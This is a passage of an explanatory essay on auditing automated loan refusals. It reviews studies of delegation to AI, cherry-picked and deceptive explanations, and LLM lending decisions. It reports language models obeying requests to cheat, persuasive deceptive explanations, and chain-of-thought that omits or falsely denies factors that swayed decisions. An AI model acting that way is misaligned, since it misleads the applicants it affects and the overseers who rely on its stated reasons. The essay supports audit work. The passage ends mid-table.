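The rate at which reviewers overrule the software is harder to interpret. A rate of zero might mean that the reviewers approve everything without checking or that the software makes no mistakes. An estimate of the software's error rate helps to tell which. If 5% of the refusals are wrong and a careful reviewer notices half of those, she should overrule about one refusal in forty. The chance that she would overrule none of 200 refusals is then about 0.6%. An auditor who has no estimate can add a few files with obvious errors and see whether the reviewers catch them.

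Reviewers can only correct what they can see. If the screen shows Wilk's score of 575, the pass mark of 600 and a button marked "confirm", a conscientious reviewer will confirm the refusal. She would need the file and the points table to notice that the postcode made the difference. She also needs the authority to overrule the software and enough time to do so without falling behind a daily target. Review is harder still when the bank buys the score from an agency, because its staff may be unable to find out how the agency calculated it.

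Logs made at the time matter because faulty memory and self-interest distort later accounts. A useful log records when the reviewer opened the file, which documents she viewed, what she concluded and when the letter went out. If the bank sent the letter at 14:02 and she opened the file at 16:30, her review played no part in the decision. A note written after Wilk complains is much weaker evidence, even if its author is sincere. Logs can still make a review look more thorough than it was, because a reviewer can leave a file open without reading it, so they are most convincing when they agree with the staffing figures and with how often reviewers overrule the machine.

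### People who decide through a machine

Even when software makes a decision alone, somebody chose its goal. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people ask for more cheating when they can leave the details to a machine. Participants reported the results of ten die rolls and earned one US cent for each point reported, so reporting a six always paid the most. In the first study, some of the 597 participants made the reports themselves, while others instructed a machine in one of three ways.

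| Who reported, and how | What the participant did | Share who were honest |
|---|---|---|
| Participant | Reported each roll | 95% |
| Machine, explicit rules | Stated what to report for each of the six results | About 75% |
| Machine, training examples | Chose one of three sets of example reports | About 50% |
| Machine, general goal | Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

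A second study, with 801 participants, let people choose whether to delegate. About half did so, and their honesty rates were much the same.

Köbis and colleagues argue that vague instructions make it morally easier to cheat. Someone who turns a dial towards profit never has to write "report a six when the die shows a two", and can plausibly deny having wanted that. Honesty fell steadily as instructions went from explicit rules to general goals, which fits this explanation. Part of the last drop may come from how the researchers classified the dial settings, because they counted only the extreme "maximize accuracy" setting as honest and the five settings between the two ends as partial cheating. But the main findings also held when they measured honesty by the reported die rolls.

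Delegation alone seems to make some people less honest, even when their instructions can't be vague. When participants had to spell out each false report, honesty still fell from 95% to about 75%, which the researchers had not expected. In a third study, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language for both human and machine agents, and they showed no clear sign of asking the machines for more cheating. They described about a quarter of their own instructions as dishonest, a far smaller share than with the dial.

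The human and machine agents differed much more than the requests they received. About half of the people told to cheat fully refused, although they were paid to comply, while the language models overwhelmingly obeyed. The researchers tested GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which newer models have since overtaken. Explicitly prohibiting cheating in the specific task reduced it most, but usually didn't stop it completely. If newer systems behave similarly, a false claim of human review hides the loss of a safeguard, because a loan officer can object to an improper instruction.

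The stakes were tiny, at most 60 cents for ten rolls, and reporting dice rolls is very different from running a bank. The experiments also measured what people requested, not why, so deniability is an interpretation. Still, the credit manager at Wilk's bank could have delegated in a similar way, by telling a developer to build the most profitable scorecard from past loans and never mentioning postcodes. "The software decided" would then be true, but it would leave out the manager's part. An investigator should therefore ask for the goal the software was given, the choice of training data and the name of whoever approved them, as well as the reviewers' logs.

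## Checking the explanation of a single decision

Suppose Dorota Wilk learns that nobody at the bank opened her file and that the software alone refused her. She still doesn't know whether her income was the reason, as stated in the letter. To find out, she can use the letter, her own records and whatever the bank will tell her if she asks.

### What one letter can prove

Suppose a bouncer turns a man away from a nightclub and says his white shoes are the reason. *The Bouncer Problem* (Le Merrer and Trédan, 2019) uses this kind of encounter to separate what the man can check from what he can't. He can see that his shoes are white and that the reason fits the outcome, since the bouncer did keep him out. But he can't tell whether the bouncer turns away everyone in white shoes.

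Wilk can make the same two checks. Her income is modest, and a modest income makes refusal more likely. The letter passes both checks, even though her income made no difference to the decision. She would also need to know whether the bank refuses other people with the same income, but she will never see the files that show this.

Le Merrer and Trédan treat an explanation as a claim that everyone to whom the reason applies gets the same outcome. They prove that someone who has only one decision and its explanation cannot tell whether the provider relied on a hidden factor, because some rule that ignores that factor always fits a single decision. An absurd reason might reveal that the provider is hiding something, but some of the rules that fit are plausible.

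The proof also assumes that the provider must explain every decision, may not misstate the applicant's details and may not give a reason that conflicts with the outcome. Real providers often work under looser limits, so their applicants are worse off than the proof assumes.

Proving that a decision relied on a hidden factor requires a second decision to compare it with. If two applicants match on every permitted factor and the bank lends to only one of them, something else made the difference. Le Merrer and Trédan prove that a system relying on a hidden factor always has at least one such pair, but the pair may be hard to find. They trained 30 small neural networks on the German Credit data, a public set of 1,000 bank customers' records, and treated four details as sensitive: employment, sex and marital status, age, and being a foreigner. They then took 50 customers and gave each one the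 sensitive details of each of the others.

Swapping all four details at once changed the networks' verdict in 4.25% of cases, and swapping only sex and marital status changed it in 0.27%. The researchers calculated that a user who wanted 99% confidence that a system did not discriminate would have to submit 160 pairs to test all four details together and 2,555 to test sex and marital status alone. A simpler calculation from the same average rates gives about 107 and 1,700. All of these are far more than an applicant could manage, and a provider can block anyone who sends so many queries.

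### Several true explanations of one decision

Several accurate explanations often fit the same decision. The bank can then choose which one to send, without having to hide something false behind a plausible reason as it has had to so far. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) argue in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* that this freedom is harmless only when both sides want the same thing. An engineer looking for faults in her own company's model wants the most revealing explanation. A bank that has refused a loan expects the applicant to use the explanation against it, so it has a motive to send one she can't contest.

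Even a simple scorecard leaves room for choice in how to explain a decision. A common kind of explanation compares an applicant with the average member of a reference group and names the factor on which she falls furthest short. Wilk's bank could compare her with all its applicants or only with those from her district.

| Factor | Wilk's points | Average of all applicants | Wilk's gap to all applicants | Average in her district | Wilk's gap to her district |
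|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 40 | 54 | −14 | 50 | −10 |
| Employment | 50 | 55 | −5 | 54 | −4 |
| Repayment record | 45 | 30 | +15 | 38 | +7 |
| Postcode | −60 | −10 | −50 | −60 | 0 |

Wilk loses the most points on her postcode when she is compared with all applicants, but on income when she is compared with her neighbours, because the bank deducts the same 60 points from all of them for their postcode. Both sets of subtractions are correct, so the bank could defend its letter by producing the district figures. Those figures explain only why Wilk scored slightly below her neighbours. The letter leaves her to assume that they also explain why the bank refused her, although she would have failed even with the highest income on the scale.

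Bordt and colleagues show the same effect with invented data on two population groups, where changing the reference group moves nearly all the weight from one factor to another. They found even more room for choice in realistic data. When they used a common type of opaque model on a 20-factor version of the German Credit data, each person had more than 100 different counterfactual explanations. On a set of medical records, two models agreed on 94% of their predictions, but the explanations for a patient could differ even when the predictions matched. On another set, the explanations for a model that was 96% accurate were hard to tell from those for the same model trained on random labels, so a plausible explanation is weak evidence that a model has learned anything at all.

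Bordt and colleagues conclude from this that complicated models have no unique true reason for a decision. That seems right if the "true reason" means a single correct ranking of how much each factor contributed. But a more specific question, such as whether the model would have approved Wilk's file with a particular other postcode, can still have a definite answer, however complicated the model is. Asking about a particular change therefore keeps the bank from choosing among the many answers it could give to "why?"

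*Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (Amgoud and Cooper, 2026) identifies five fundamentally different types of counterfactual explanation, some about a single case and others about a system's reasoning as a whole. A single decision can also have several counterfactual explanations. In an example from *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026), a lender refuses a loan to a 30-year-old woman who has a temporary contract and earns €25,000. If the lender prefers explanations with the fewest changes, it should tell her that she would have got the loan if she had been a man earning €28,000. If it prefers the smallest overall change, it can tell her that she would have got the loan if she had been a year older, had a permanent contract and earned €1,000 more, although this change is only slightly smaller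 than the first. Both preferences are reasonable, but only the first explanation reveals that her sex mattered.

Hinns and colleagues define cherry-picking as a provider's departure from its own stated preference among explanations. They tested whether an auditor could detect it. Their imaginary provider used census data and claimed to choose the explanation with the fewest changes, but avoided any that mentioned sex, relationship or marital status. The auditor knew the stated procedure and could rerun it. The first ten explanations all looked consistent with the claim, but eight of the first hundred did not. When the provider claimed to use a finer measure of distance, the first ten were enough to expose the cherry-picking.

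Explanations that avoid sensitive factors are not reliably worse in other respects either. In 25 of 100 paired comparisons, they needed fewer changes on average than explanations free to mention anything, so an auditor can't rely on poor quality to detect selection. Rerunning the procedure also can't reveal alternatives that the provider tried and left out, so Hinns and colleagues recommend that regulators set the method for each sector in advance. Wilk is in a much weaker position than their auditor, because she has one explanation and no procedure to rerun.

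### How often a respectable reason is available

A provider that wants to defend a bad decision needs a reason that will pass some checking. In *How to Explain and Justify Almost Any Decision*, Zhou and Joachims (2023) measured how often such a reason exists. They used records of 6,172 criminal defendants in Broward County, Florida, which include whether each person reoffended within two years. They kept 1,235 as test cases and treated the other 4,937 as a public record that anyone could use to check a reason.

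Their fairly demanding standard allowed a reason to cite at most two facts about the defendant, drawn from earlier convictions and the current charge but never from race, sex or age. It also required that people who shared those facts had reoffended significantly more or less often than defendants in general. A defendant could therefore confirm that the reason was true of him, that the public record supported it and that it pointed towards the decision he received.

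The researchers looked for such reasons for the decisions of four systems. The original system used the risk ratings from COMPAS, a privately maintained tool that predicts reoffending. A second ranked people by race alone, a third always predicted correctly, and a fourth decided at random.

| Decision system | Decisions with an acceptable reason | Average share of cases fitting a reason that had the same outcome |
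|---|---|---|
| Original | 91% | 67% |
| Racist | 88% | 61% |
| Always correct | 92% | 66% |
| Random | 83% | 49% |

For 846 of the 1,235 defendants, about 68%, an acceptable reason existed for either decision. This can happen because everyone belongs to many groups at once. A man may have several earlier convictions, which tend to go with more reoffending, and face a type of charge that tends to go with less. Whoever writes the explanation can cite whichever fact suits the outcome. For these 846 defendants, the existence of a true and well-supported reason therefore gave no information about whether the system had treated them properly.

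Zhou and Joachims next supposed that everyone could see all the cases, decisions and reasons. This revealed contradictions, because a reason given to one defendant often described others who had received the opposite decision. The last column of the table measures this. On average, 61% of the cases that fitted the racist system's reasons had the same outcome, compared with only 66% for the system with perfect predictions. Even honest reasons contradict one another, because a reason that cites two facts leaves out others that matter. No obvious threshold separates contradictions caused by bad faith from those caused by brevity.

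The researchers found a clearer sign when they wrote their own reasons, allowing up to three facts and adding race to the list. Among cases that fit a reason, the share with the same outcome rose from 62% to 92% for the racist system, but only from 67% to 69% for the original system. This comparison requires the decisions and the facts of each case, but not the provider's explanations. Bordt and colleagues similarly argue that an examiner who can query a system to check its explanations would do better to ignore them and test the decisions directly.

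The study is limited because it simulated everything on one set of records and assumed that defendants would accept any reason that met the standard, although a lawyer might well ask why the court had ignored the other facts. Lenders usually hold more data about each person, which should give them more reasons to choose from, as Zhou and Joachims suspect. Worryingly, deciding by race alone reduced the supply of acceptable reasons by only three percentage points.

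### How convincing a false reason can be

Most people decide whether to believe a reason just by reading it, without checking it against public records. *Deceptive AI Systems That Give Explanations Are More Convincing Than Honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) studied this with 1,192 participants. Each participant rated 20 news headlines or trivia statements from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), then saw an AI system's verdict and could revise the rating. About half of the verdicts were wrong. Some participants saw only the verdict, and others also saw a reason written by the language model GPT-3.

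A wrong verdict given without a reason raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding a deceptive reason increased these effects by 0.32 and 0.72 points respectively, so most of the harm came from the verdict itself. Deceptive reasons also changed belief more than honest ones did, by 0.40 points for true headlines and 0.29 for false ones, though the researchers had not planned this comparison.

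Participants believed false headlines less, by 0.35 points, when the deceptive reason was logically invalid, meaning that it would not establish the verdict even if it were true. For true headlines, the researchers found no clear effect of validity. Scoring well on a test of reflective thinking did not significantly protect participants. Participants who said they knew a lot about a topic were, if anything, more likely to believe false headlines after reading a deceptive reason.

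Wilk can apply the same test by asking whether the bank's reason, if true, would be enough to refuse her. This would expose an implausible reason, such as her preferred repayment date, but not a false claim of "insufficient income", because a low enough income is grounds for refusing a loan. A sensible bank that gives a false reason will choose a plausible one.

GPT-3 is now several generations out of date, and Danry and colleagues used only its best explanations. Newer experiments have had more mixed results. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked 320 people to judge whether a person earned above a certain income or whether a student had passed a course. GPT-4o gave them a prediction, either alone or with a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation.

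None of the explanations made people's judgements meaningfully more accurate than showing them the prediction alone, but they made people follow the model more often, whether it was right or wrong. Participants learned the correct answer after every case, so they had a chance to find out how far to trust the model. A refused loan applicant rarely has that chance, because she almost never finds out whether she would have repaid.

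*When AI Persuades* (Fan, Zhang and Yuan, 2026) reports an experiment in which over 200 participants trusted misleading explanations of wrong answers nearly as much as ordinary explanations. The most effective misleading explanations resembled expert writing, with citations or statistics and the neutral tone that refusal letters from banks also tend to have.

Two studies of persuasion suggest that true claims are not reliably more persuasive than false ones, though neither study concerned decisions about individuals. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), language models argued for or against conspiracy theories and could substantially raise or lower average belief in them, although later corrections reversed the increases. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025),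 Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek v3 steered people towards wrong answers more effectively than humans who were paid to do so.

The participants in these experiments judged headlines, quiz questions and other people's circumstances. Wilk wants the loan and would be glad to find the bank at fault, so she will probably be more sceptical than they were. But scepticism alone won't help her tell a false letter from an honest one, and if she distrusts every letter, she may ignore one that correctly tells her how to get the loan.

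### What explanations are still good for

The strongest of these results concern hidden discrimination, but many applicants simply believe the bank made a mistake and want it corrected. An explanation can help with that even if it cannot prove the bank was honest. Zhou and Joachims accept that explanations given in good faith may benefit individuals. European law also gives people a right to an explanation, which, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, must be sufficient for them to check and contest the result.

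*Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) observes that people generally agree that being able to contest decisions is important, but have written much less about what an explanation must contain to make this possible. To answer this question, Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, distinguish contesting a decision from what researchers call recourse, which means accepting the decision and changing one's circumstances to get a better one. Wilk would be seeking recourse if she stayed with her employer for four more years and applied again, but contesting the decision if she argued that the bank should have lent to her in the first place.

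Counterfactual explanations are better suited to recourse. *Explanation Design in Strategic Learning* (2025) uses a theoretical model to argue that explanations recommending an action can be designed so that following them does not harm the recipient. Advice to wait four years is safe for Wilk in this sense, but it still conceals the postcode's role in the decision.

Freiesleben and colleagues prove that three popular kinds of explanation provide weaker grounds for contesting a decision than researchers had assumed. Suppose an explanation indicates that Wilk would have had a better chance of approval if she had asked for a larger loan. This odd result suggests that the model has a fault, but the model might be wrong about larger loans and right about hers. Even if she is right that asking for more shouldn't improve her chances, the explanation shows only that the model errs somewhere among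 cases like hers, as most models do.

They identify three kinds of evidence that can justify reversing a decision by the bank's own standards. The simplest is an error in the data, if correcting it would change the result. Another is relevant evidence that the model didn't use. The bank's scorecard doesn't record rent, so if Wilk really has €600 left each month, as in one version of her case, her bank statements are evidence of this kind. They are directly relevant to her ability to repay, though they don't prove that she will.

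The remaining kind is disagreement between equally good models. A bank makes many arbitrary choices while training a machine-learning model, and other choices would have produced one that is just as accurate overall but treats some applicants differently. If the bank trained 100 such models, and 70 would refuse Wilk while 30 would lend to her, at least 30 must be wrong about her, whichever answer is right. That 30% is the minimum risk of error in picking one of these models at random, not the chance that her own refusal is wrong. The disagreement shows that her result depended partly on an arbitrary choice, which gives her a good argument for asking a person to look again.

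Freiesleben and colleagues say the GDPR arguably already gives people rights to such evidence. They accept that training many models and answering every applicant's submissions would be expensive, and that access to a model might expose trade secrets. Their account works best when the bank and the applicant both want the right answer. A bank that wants to lend to people who will repay should welcome Wilk's statements, but it may not care about them if it has decided to do less business in her district whatever her finances. The researchers leave open who should mediate in that case.

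### A procedure for the person refused

Wilk can take four steps without a lawyer or a statistician. This order makes sense because the early steps take little effort and may get her the loan without her having to prove deception.

1. Check the facts. She should ask for the data the bank used and compare them with her own records, including facts the letter doesn't mention. Suppose she has in fact worked for the bus company for ten years, but the bank counted only from the renewal of her contract six years ago. Correcting this adds 30 points, takes her to 605 and gets her the loan. The correction works even though the letter named the wrong reason, and she may never learn about the postcode.

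2. Ask what would have changed the decision, starting with the factor in the letter. "What income would have been enough?" is a better question than "why did you refuse me?" The true answer is that no income would have been enough. If the bank names a figure, it has made a claim that she can test. She should then ask the same about each of the other factors, including her postcode, so that the bank can't choose which one to discuss. Her request has some legal support, since the Court of Justice has indicated, according to SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026), that telling people how different data would have altered the result could be appropriate.

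3. Resubmit the case with one change. If the bank has an online calculator that uses the same scorecard, Wilk can enter her details unchanged to confirm that it still refuses her. She can then raise only the income, and after that change only the postcode. She would see a refusal, another refusal and an approval. She should not put false details in a real application, which could amount to fraud. Where no calculator exists, she can ask the bank to run the variations for her, as Freiesleben and colleagues propose, though she then has to trust its answers.

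4. Compare with other people. Wilk's colleagues at the bus depot are on the same pay scale, which makes them unusually good comparisons. A driver with the same pay, six years' service and a clean record, but an address across the city, would score 635 and get the loan. The best match is someone who is no better than Wilk on any factor except the one she suspects. Someone who earns less and got a loan is weaker evidence, because long service may have made up for the low pay.

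If changing one factor reverses the decision, that factor made a difference in Wilk's case. A factor may have counted even if changing it leaves the refusal in place, because another ground may have been enough to refuse her. A single pair can't show how often the postcode affects decisions about other people, which would take a statistical paired test over many cases. Wilk should enter the unchanged file first, because the bank may have changed its scorecard since it refused her.

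If she points to her colleague's approval, the bank will probably reply that the two files differ in some way she can't see, and it may be right. She can take both cases to the ombudsman and ask for the points behind each, which is a much narrower request than asking the bank to explain its whole system. If she finds no suspicious match among a dozen colleagues, she has learned little, because Le Merrer and Trédan put the number of pairs needed in the hundreds or thousands. Clearing the bank of giving false explanations, rather than catching it in one, requires a system-wide audit.

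## Testing the reasons that language models give

Suppose Dorota Wilk's bank replaces its scorecard with a language model. The model reads each application, writes a few paragraphs of reasoning and then answers "approve" or "refuse". The bank copies the reasoning into its letters, so applicants get more than the single phrase they got before. But there is no points table to check the reasoning against, and it can still leave out whatever determined the decision.

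### Why written reasoning is not a record of the decision

A chain of thought is the reasoning that a model writes before its answer. It often improves the answer, because the model can break a problem into steps and build on the results. It can also shape the decision that follows. But the model can still draw on the application itself, so Wilk's postcode can affect the decision directly. The postcode can also affect the reasoning, for example by making the model a little more likely to call her income "modest" than "steady". The reasoning would then lead naturally to a refusal without mentioning the postcode.

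A language model can give a false reason without any intent to deceive. Models learn from human texts, which presumably explain most loan refusals by citing income and debt, so a model that refuses a loan is likely to cite them too, regardless of what caused the decision.

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes an experiment in which reordering the options in multiple-choice questions cut models' accuracy by up to 36%. The models' reasoning never mentioned the order and gave arguments for whichever option they had picked. Other researchers put a hint at the answer in the question and check whether the model's reasoning discloses that it used the hint. According to *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), even models trained specifically to reason disclosed this less than 20% of the time.

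*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that a model's written reasoning tends to be faithful if the model needs it to perform well, but also evidence that models can go on reasoning long after they have settled on an answer. Both situations probably arise in a loan decision. A model may have to write out the sums to find that repayments would take 38% of an applicant's income. But no sum determines whether 38% is too much, and the applicant's postcode could influence that judgement without appearing in the written reasoning.

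### Finding a factor the model doesn't mention

Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, treat the reasoning as one more output to test and assume nothing about what happens inside the model. They look for unverbalised factors, which shift a model's decisions but don't appear among its stated reasons. An auditor needs only black-box access to do the same, in six steps:

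1. Propose factors. Software sorts the applications into ten groups of similar ones. A language model reads three from each group and lists features that might sway a decision, such as the applicant's religion or tone of writing. It sees only the applications, not the decisions. For loans it proposed 256 factors, and 152 remained after the researchers' software removed duplicates and factors it couldn't vary cleanly.
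2. Create paired cases. Another model writes two versions of each application that differ only in the factor.
3. Count reversed decisions. The model under test decides both versions, and the auditor counts the pairs in which it approved only one, separately for each direction.
4. Apply McNemar's test, which calculates whether the reversals lean one way more than chance would explain.
5. Correct for multiple tests. An auditor who tested 100 irrelevant factors at the usual 5% level would flag about five of them by luck. Arcuschin and colleagues therefore divide 0.05 by the number of factors tested, which gives thresholds between 0.0003 and 0.0016.
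6. Check whether the model cited the factor. Another language model reads the reasoning in the reversed pairs. If more than 30% of it cites the factor as a reason, the factor doesn't count as unverbalised.

To save money, the software discards factors that the model cites in more than 30% of ordinary cases. It starts with about 200 applications, doubles the number at each stage, and stops testing a factor once the result is clear or has no realistic chance of becoming clear.

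The researchers tested the method by giving a model, Gemma 3 27B, preferences they had chosen. They told it to hide the preference in 40 trials and to state it openly in another 40. The method found 34 of the hidden preferences and correctly did not flag any of the 40 open ones as hidden. It missed the other six because the software that checks whether the model cited a factor wrongly counted ordinary financial language as a mention of it.

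### A worked example of McNemar's test

Suppose an auditor writes two versions of each of 2,500 applications to Wilk's bank, one with an address in Wilk's district and one with an address across the city. The model approves only the version from across the city in 150 pairs and only the version from Wilk's district in 90. It gives both versions the same decision in the remaining 2,260 pairs.

The effect is the difference between the two counts as a share of all pairs, (150 − 90) / 2,500, or 2.4 percentage points. But language models usually generate text partly at random, so the same application can get different decisions on different runs. The auditor has to rule out chance as the cause of the 60 extra reversals.

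If the address made no difference, each of the 240 reversals would be equally likely to go either way, like the toss of a coin. The auditor would then expect about 120 in each direction, give or take 8 or so. The actual count of 150 is nearly four times that margin away. McNemar's test expresses this as a single number:

(150 − 90)² / (150 + 90) = 3,600 / 240 = 15

Chance alone would produce a value this large about once in 9,000 tests, a probability of roughly 0.0001. That is below even the strictest corrected threshold, so the auditor can conclude that the address affects decisions. A less predictable model could have produced 630 reversals in one direction and 570 in the other. The effect would still be 2.4 points, but the statistic would be only 3,600 / 1,200 = 3, which is too small to be significant even without the correction.

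The old scorecard always gave the same file the same score, so a single reversed pair was enough to show that the postcode mattered. A reversed pair is much weaker evidence about a language model, which can reach different decisions on the same file. An applicant who wanted to show that her address made the difference would have to submit both versions many times, and the auditor can't tell which of the 150 reversals were due to the address.

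McNemar's test also detects an effect only if it favors one direction overall. If the address helped 120 applicants and hurt 120 others, the statistic would be zero. The auditor can check for this by submitting each application twice without changing it. If randomness alone reverses far fewer than 240 decisions, the address probably affects decisions in both directions.

### What seven models left out

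Arcuschin and colleagues tested seven models on three tasks. The models were Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1, Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 2.5 Flash, QwQ-32B and two sizes of Gemma 3 (12B and 27B).

| Task | Applications | Unverbalised factors found in at least one model | Size of effects, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | 1,336 | Gender, race, fluency in Spanish | 2.7 to 5.1 |
| Loans | 2,500 | Gender, ethnicity, religion, command of English, formal tone | 1.5 to 6.0 |
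| University admissions | 1,500 | Gender, race | 2.6 to 6.0 |

Every gender effect the researchers found favoured women, and every racial or ethnic effect favoured minorities. They suggest that safety training may have overcorrected for older prejudices, but they have no direct evidence for this. They use "bias" to mean any systematic shift, fair or unfair. An effect of three percentage points changes about 30 decisions in every 1,000.

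In the loan task, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often than otherwise identical applicants from the majority religion. It cited religion in only 12.4% of the cases where its decision reversed. In one pair of applications with the same figures, it treated the applicant's debts as an insurmountable problem in one version and as outweighed by creditworthiness in the other.

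Another pair involved a janitor with an income of $156,564. When the application described him as Caucasian, the model refused the loan, giving as its reasons that the income was far more than janitors usually earn and that fraud was possible. When it described him as African American, the model approved the loan and cited the same figure as a strong income. Either explanation would seem reasonable to someone who read it alone because, as with the criminal defendants in Zhou and Joachims's study, the file contained a plausible reason for either decision. Ethnicity shifted this model's loan decisions by 6.0 points, but the model cited it in only 1.7% of reversed cases.

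These effects are small enough for measurement error to matter. Only 35 of the 52 have 95% confidence intervals that exclude zero, although all 52 passed the stricter corrected test. The results probably differ because the researchers' formula for the intervals treats the two versions of each application as if they came from different people, which makes the intervals too wide.

The models' reasoning still usually cited the factors with the largest effects. Living near the job, for example, raised one model's rate of offering interviews by 20 points, and its reasoning mentioned this every time. On the loan task, QwQ-32B, a model trained to reason, cited 96 of its 99 influential factors often enough to pass the 30% test, and a standard model built on the same base cited 104 of 107. Training a model to reason made no visible difference here, although an earlier study found that reasoning models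 disclosed their use of planted hints 59% of the time and other models only 7%. A hint such as "a Stanford professor thinks the answer is B" is probably easier for a model to report than a slight preference for formal prose.

### How often is often enough?

The 30% limit is arbitrary, but the results don't depend much on it because models mostly cited a factor either regularly or hardly ever. Among 1,185 combinations of factor and model with reversed decisions, only 8.2% had citation rates between 20% and 40%. Religion, at 12.4%, would also count as unverbalised under a 20% limit.

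The limit is more of a problem for someone who wants to know whether letters are honest. Suppose a model's letters cite the postcode in 40% of the cases where it reverses the decision. The postcode then passes as a cited factor, yet 60% of the applicants whose result depended on it would get letters that don't mention it. An average over other people's letters can't show Wilk whether her own is honest. A bank could set a much lower limit, or report the citation rate itself, which is more informative than a pass or fail.

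The definition also counts a factor as cited when the model mentions it only to deny that it mattered. Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned demographic details far more often than the other models, but in loan decisions it sometimes added that they were "noted but irrelevant to financial underwriting". If the details did affect the decision, the denial is worse than silence because it is a false claim of fairness. The method still treats the factor as disclosed and discards it. Arcuschin and colleagues list this among the method's limitations. An auditor of justifications should count denials separately.

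The software that checks for citations agreed with human readers on 84 of 100 samples. Most of its errors were reports of a citation where the readers found none, so the method probably misses some unverbalised factors. The method also can't find a factor that nobody has proposed, so a clean result covers only the factors the auditor tested.

### When the decisions match but the reasons differ

So far, Wilk's case has been about whether her postcode changed the decision. A neighbourhood can also change the reason a refused applicant is given, even if the applicant would have been refused anyway. In *Hidden in the Reasons*, Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026) tested for both effects using real home loan applications that American lenders had refused in 2023.

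They built 8,373 matched pairs across five states. One version of each pair kept the applicant's actual neighbourhood, which had a large Black, Hispanic or Asian population. The other moved the same applicant to a mostly White neighbourhood with a similar income level in the same metropolitan area. The models received the neighbourhood's relative income and the minority share of its population, but not the applicant's race. Each model had to approve or deny the loan and, if it denied the loan, choose its reasons from nine standard codes. All four were small open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the internal values that a developer sets through training.

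Three of the models denied the minority-neighbourhood version significantly more often. Llama-3.1-8B had the largest gap, at 20.6 percentage points. It denied about 55% of applicants in Hispanic neighbourhoods of New York and 34% of the same applicants in White ones.

The fourth model, Mistral-7B, had an average difference in approval rates between groups of only 0.6 points. An auditor who checked only this measure, known as the demographic parity gap, might have passed the model. But among New York applicants it denied in both versions, it gave an average of 3.47 reasons in Hispanic neighbourhoods and 2.56 in White ones. It also used the code "Other" for 51.3% of the Hispanic-neighbourhood versions, compared with 7.7% of the White ones. A refused applicant in the Hispanic neighbourhood would therefore have had more problems to fix, with less information about what they were.

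Some of the models' reasons had no basis in the file. Llama-Open-Finance-8B, a model adapted for financial work, cited credit history in 52.6% of its denials in Black neighbourhoods of Georgia and 45.9% in the matched White ones, although the prompt contained no information about anyone's credit history. Llama-3.1-8B cited collateral more often in minority neighbourhoods, although the size of the loan relative to the property's value was identical in both versions. The lenders' own records don't explain these extra reasons, most of which the lender had not given the same applicant.

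### How anti-bias instructions made reasons vaguer

Agarwal and colleagues also tried three instructions meant to prevent discrimination: to be fair and obey the law on equal credit, to ignore the neighbourhood's demographics, and to act as a fair-lending examiner. None worked for all four models. Telling Llama-3.1-8B to ignore the demographics cut its average gap from 12.0 to 5.6 points, but the examiner role raised it to 14.1. Telling Qwen2.5-7B to be fair and obey the law raised its gap from 4.1 to 6.8.

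The instructions had a more consistent effect on the use of "Other". The researchers compared the two versions of each application separately for every model, state and group, making 60 comparisons. Without instructions, the models cited "Other" significantly more often for minority neighbourhoods in 20 comparisons. The appeal to fairness raised the number to 35, and the examiner role raised it to 29.

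Qwen2.5-7B changed most clearly after the appeal to fairness. It then gave applicants in Black neighbourhoods of Illinois fewer reasons than the same applicants in White ones, 4.39 against 5.21. It cited "Other" in 68.1% of the denials in Black neighbourhoods and 41.7% in White ones, while citing nearly every specific reason less often. Someone who only counted reasons might mistake this for an improvement, but "Other" is as hard to dispute as any vague refusal and may conflict with the American rule that lenders must state specific reasons. A bank that added an appeal to fairness in good faith could make its letters harder to challenge without making its decisions fairer.

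These figures are probably poor estimates of discrimination by real lenders. The public records lack credit scores, savings and employment history, so the models may have relied on the neighbourhood because they had little other information. The researchers also used one prompt format for every model instead of the format each was trained on, which may have weakened the anti-bias instructions in particular. They also note that lenders are more likely to use larger models.

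In *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models*, Veldanda (2026) fixed the decision in advance to isolate the explanations. Five larger models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, explained a stated outcome to people who differed in gender, race, age or religion. The explanations differed significantly on all eight measures, such as length, tone and reading level. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because Veldanda measured the size of each difference regardless of its direction, and almost any change to a prompt alters a model's wording somewhat. Comparing explanations for two names from the same group would show how much variation to expect from a change of name alone.

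The differences with a consistent direction are more informative. Explanations given to women were about 17 words longer than those given to men. Explanations given to Muslim applicants made on average 1.55 fewer distinct points than those given to Christian applicants, though this result rests on only 40 pairs. Veldanda found no significant difference in length by race. Telling two of the models to be fair didn't significantly reduce the differences in length or tone. Nobody has checked whether human readers would notice these differences or find them unfair.

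### True reasons that don't help

The bank could also keep its scorecard and use a language model only to write the letters. The model then explains a decision it didn't make, and the bank knows exactly which rules led to the refusal. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* tests how well 20 models do this job, using 420 refusals from rule systems, including those for American food assistance, student aid and public housing.

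The danger is that the letter names only one of several grounds that were each enough for refusal, as in the version of Wilk's case with two outstanding loans. Gemma-4-12B's explanation of why a family was refused public housing, for example, cited the family's assets but left out the home it owned, which was also enough to exclude it. The study counts an explanation as useful only if changing the things it cites could turn the refusal into an approval.

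| Models | Useful explanations when several grounds applied |
|---|---|
| Small open models (8 to 21 billion parameters) | 23% to 70% |
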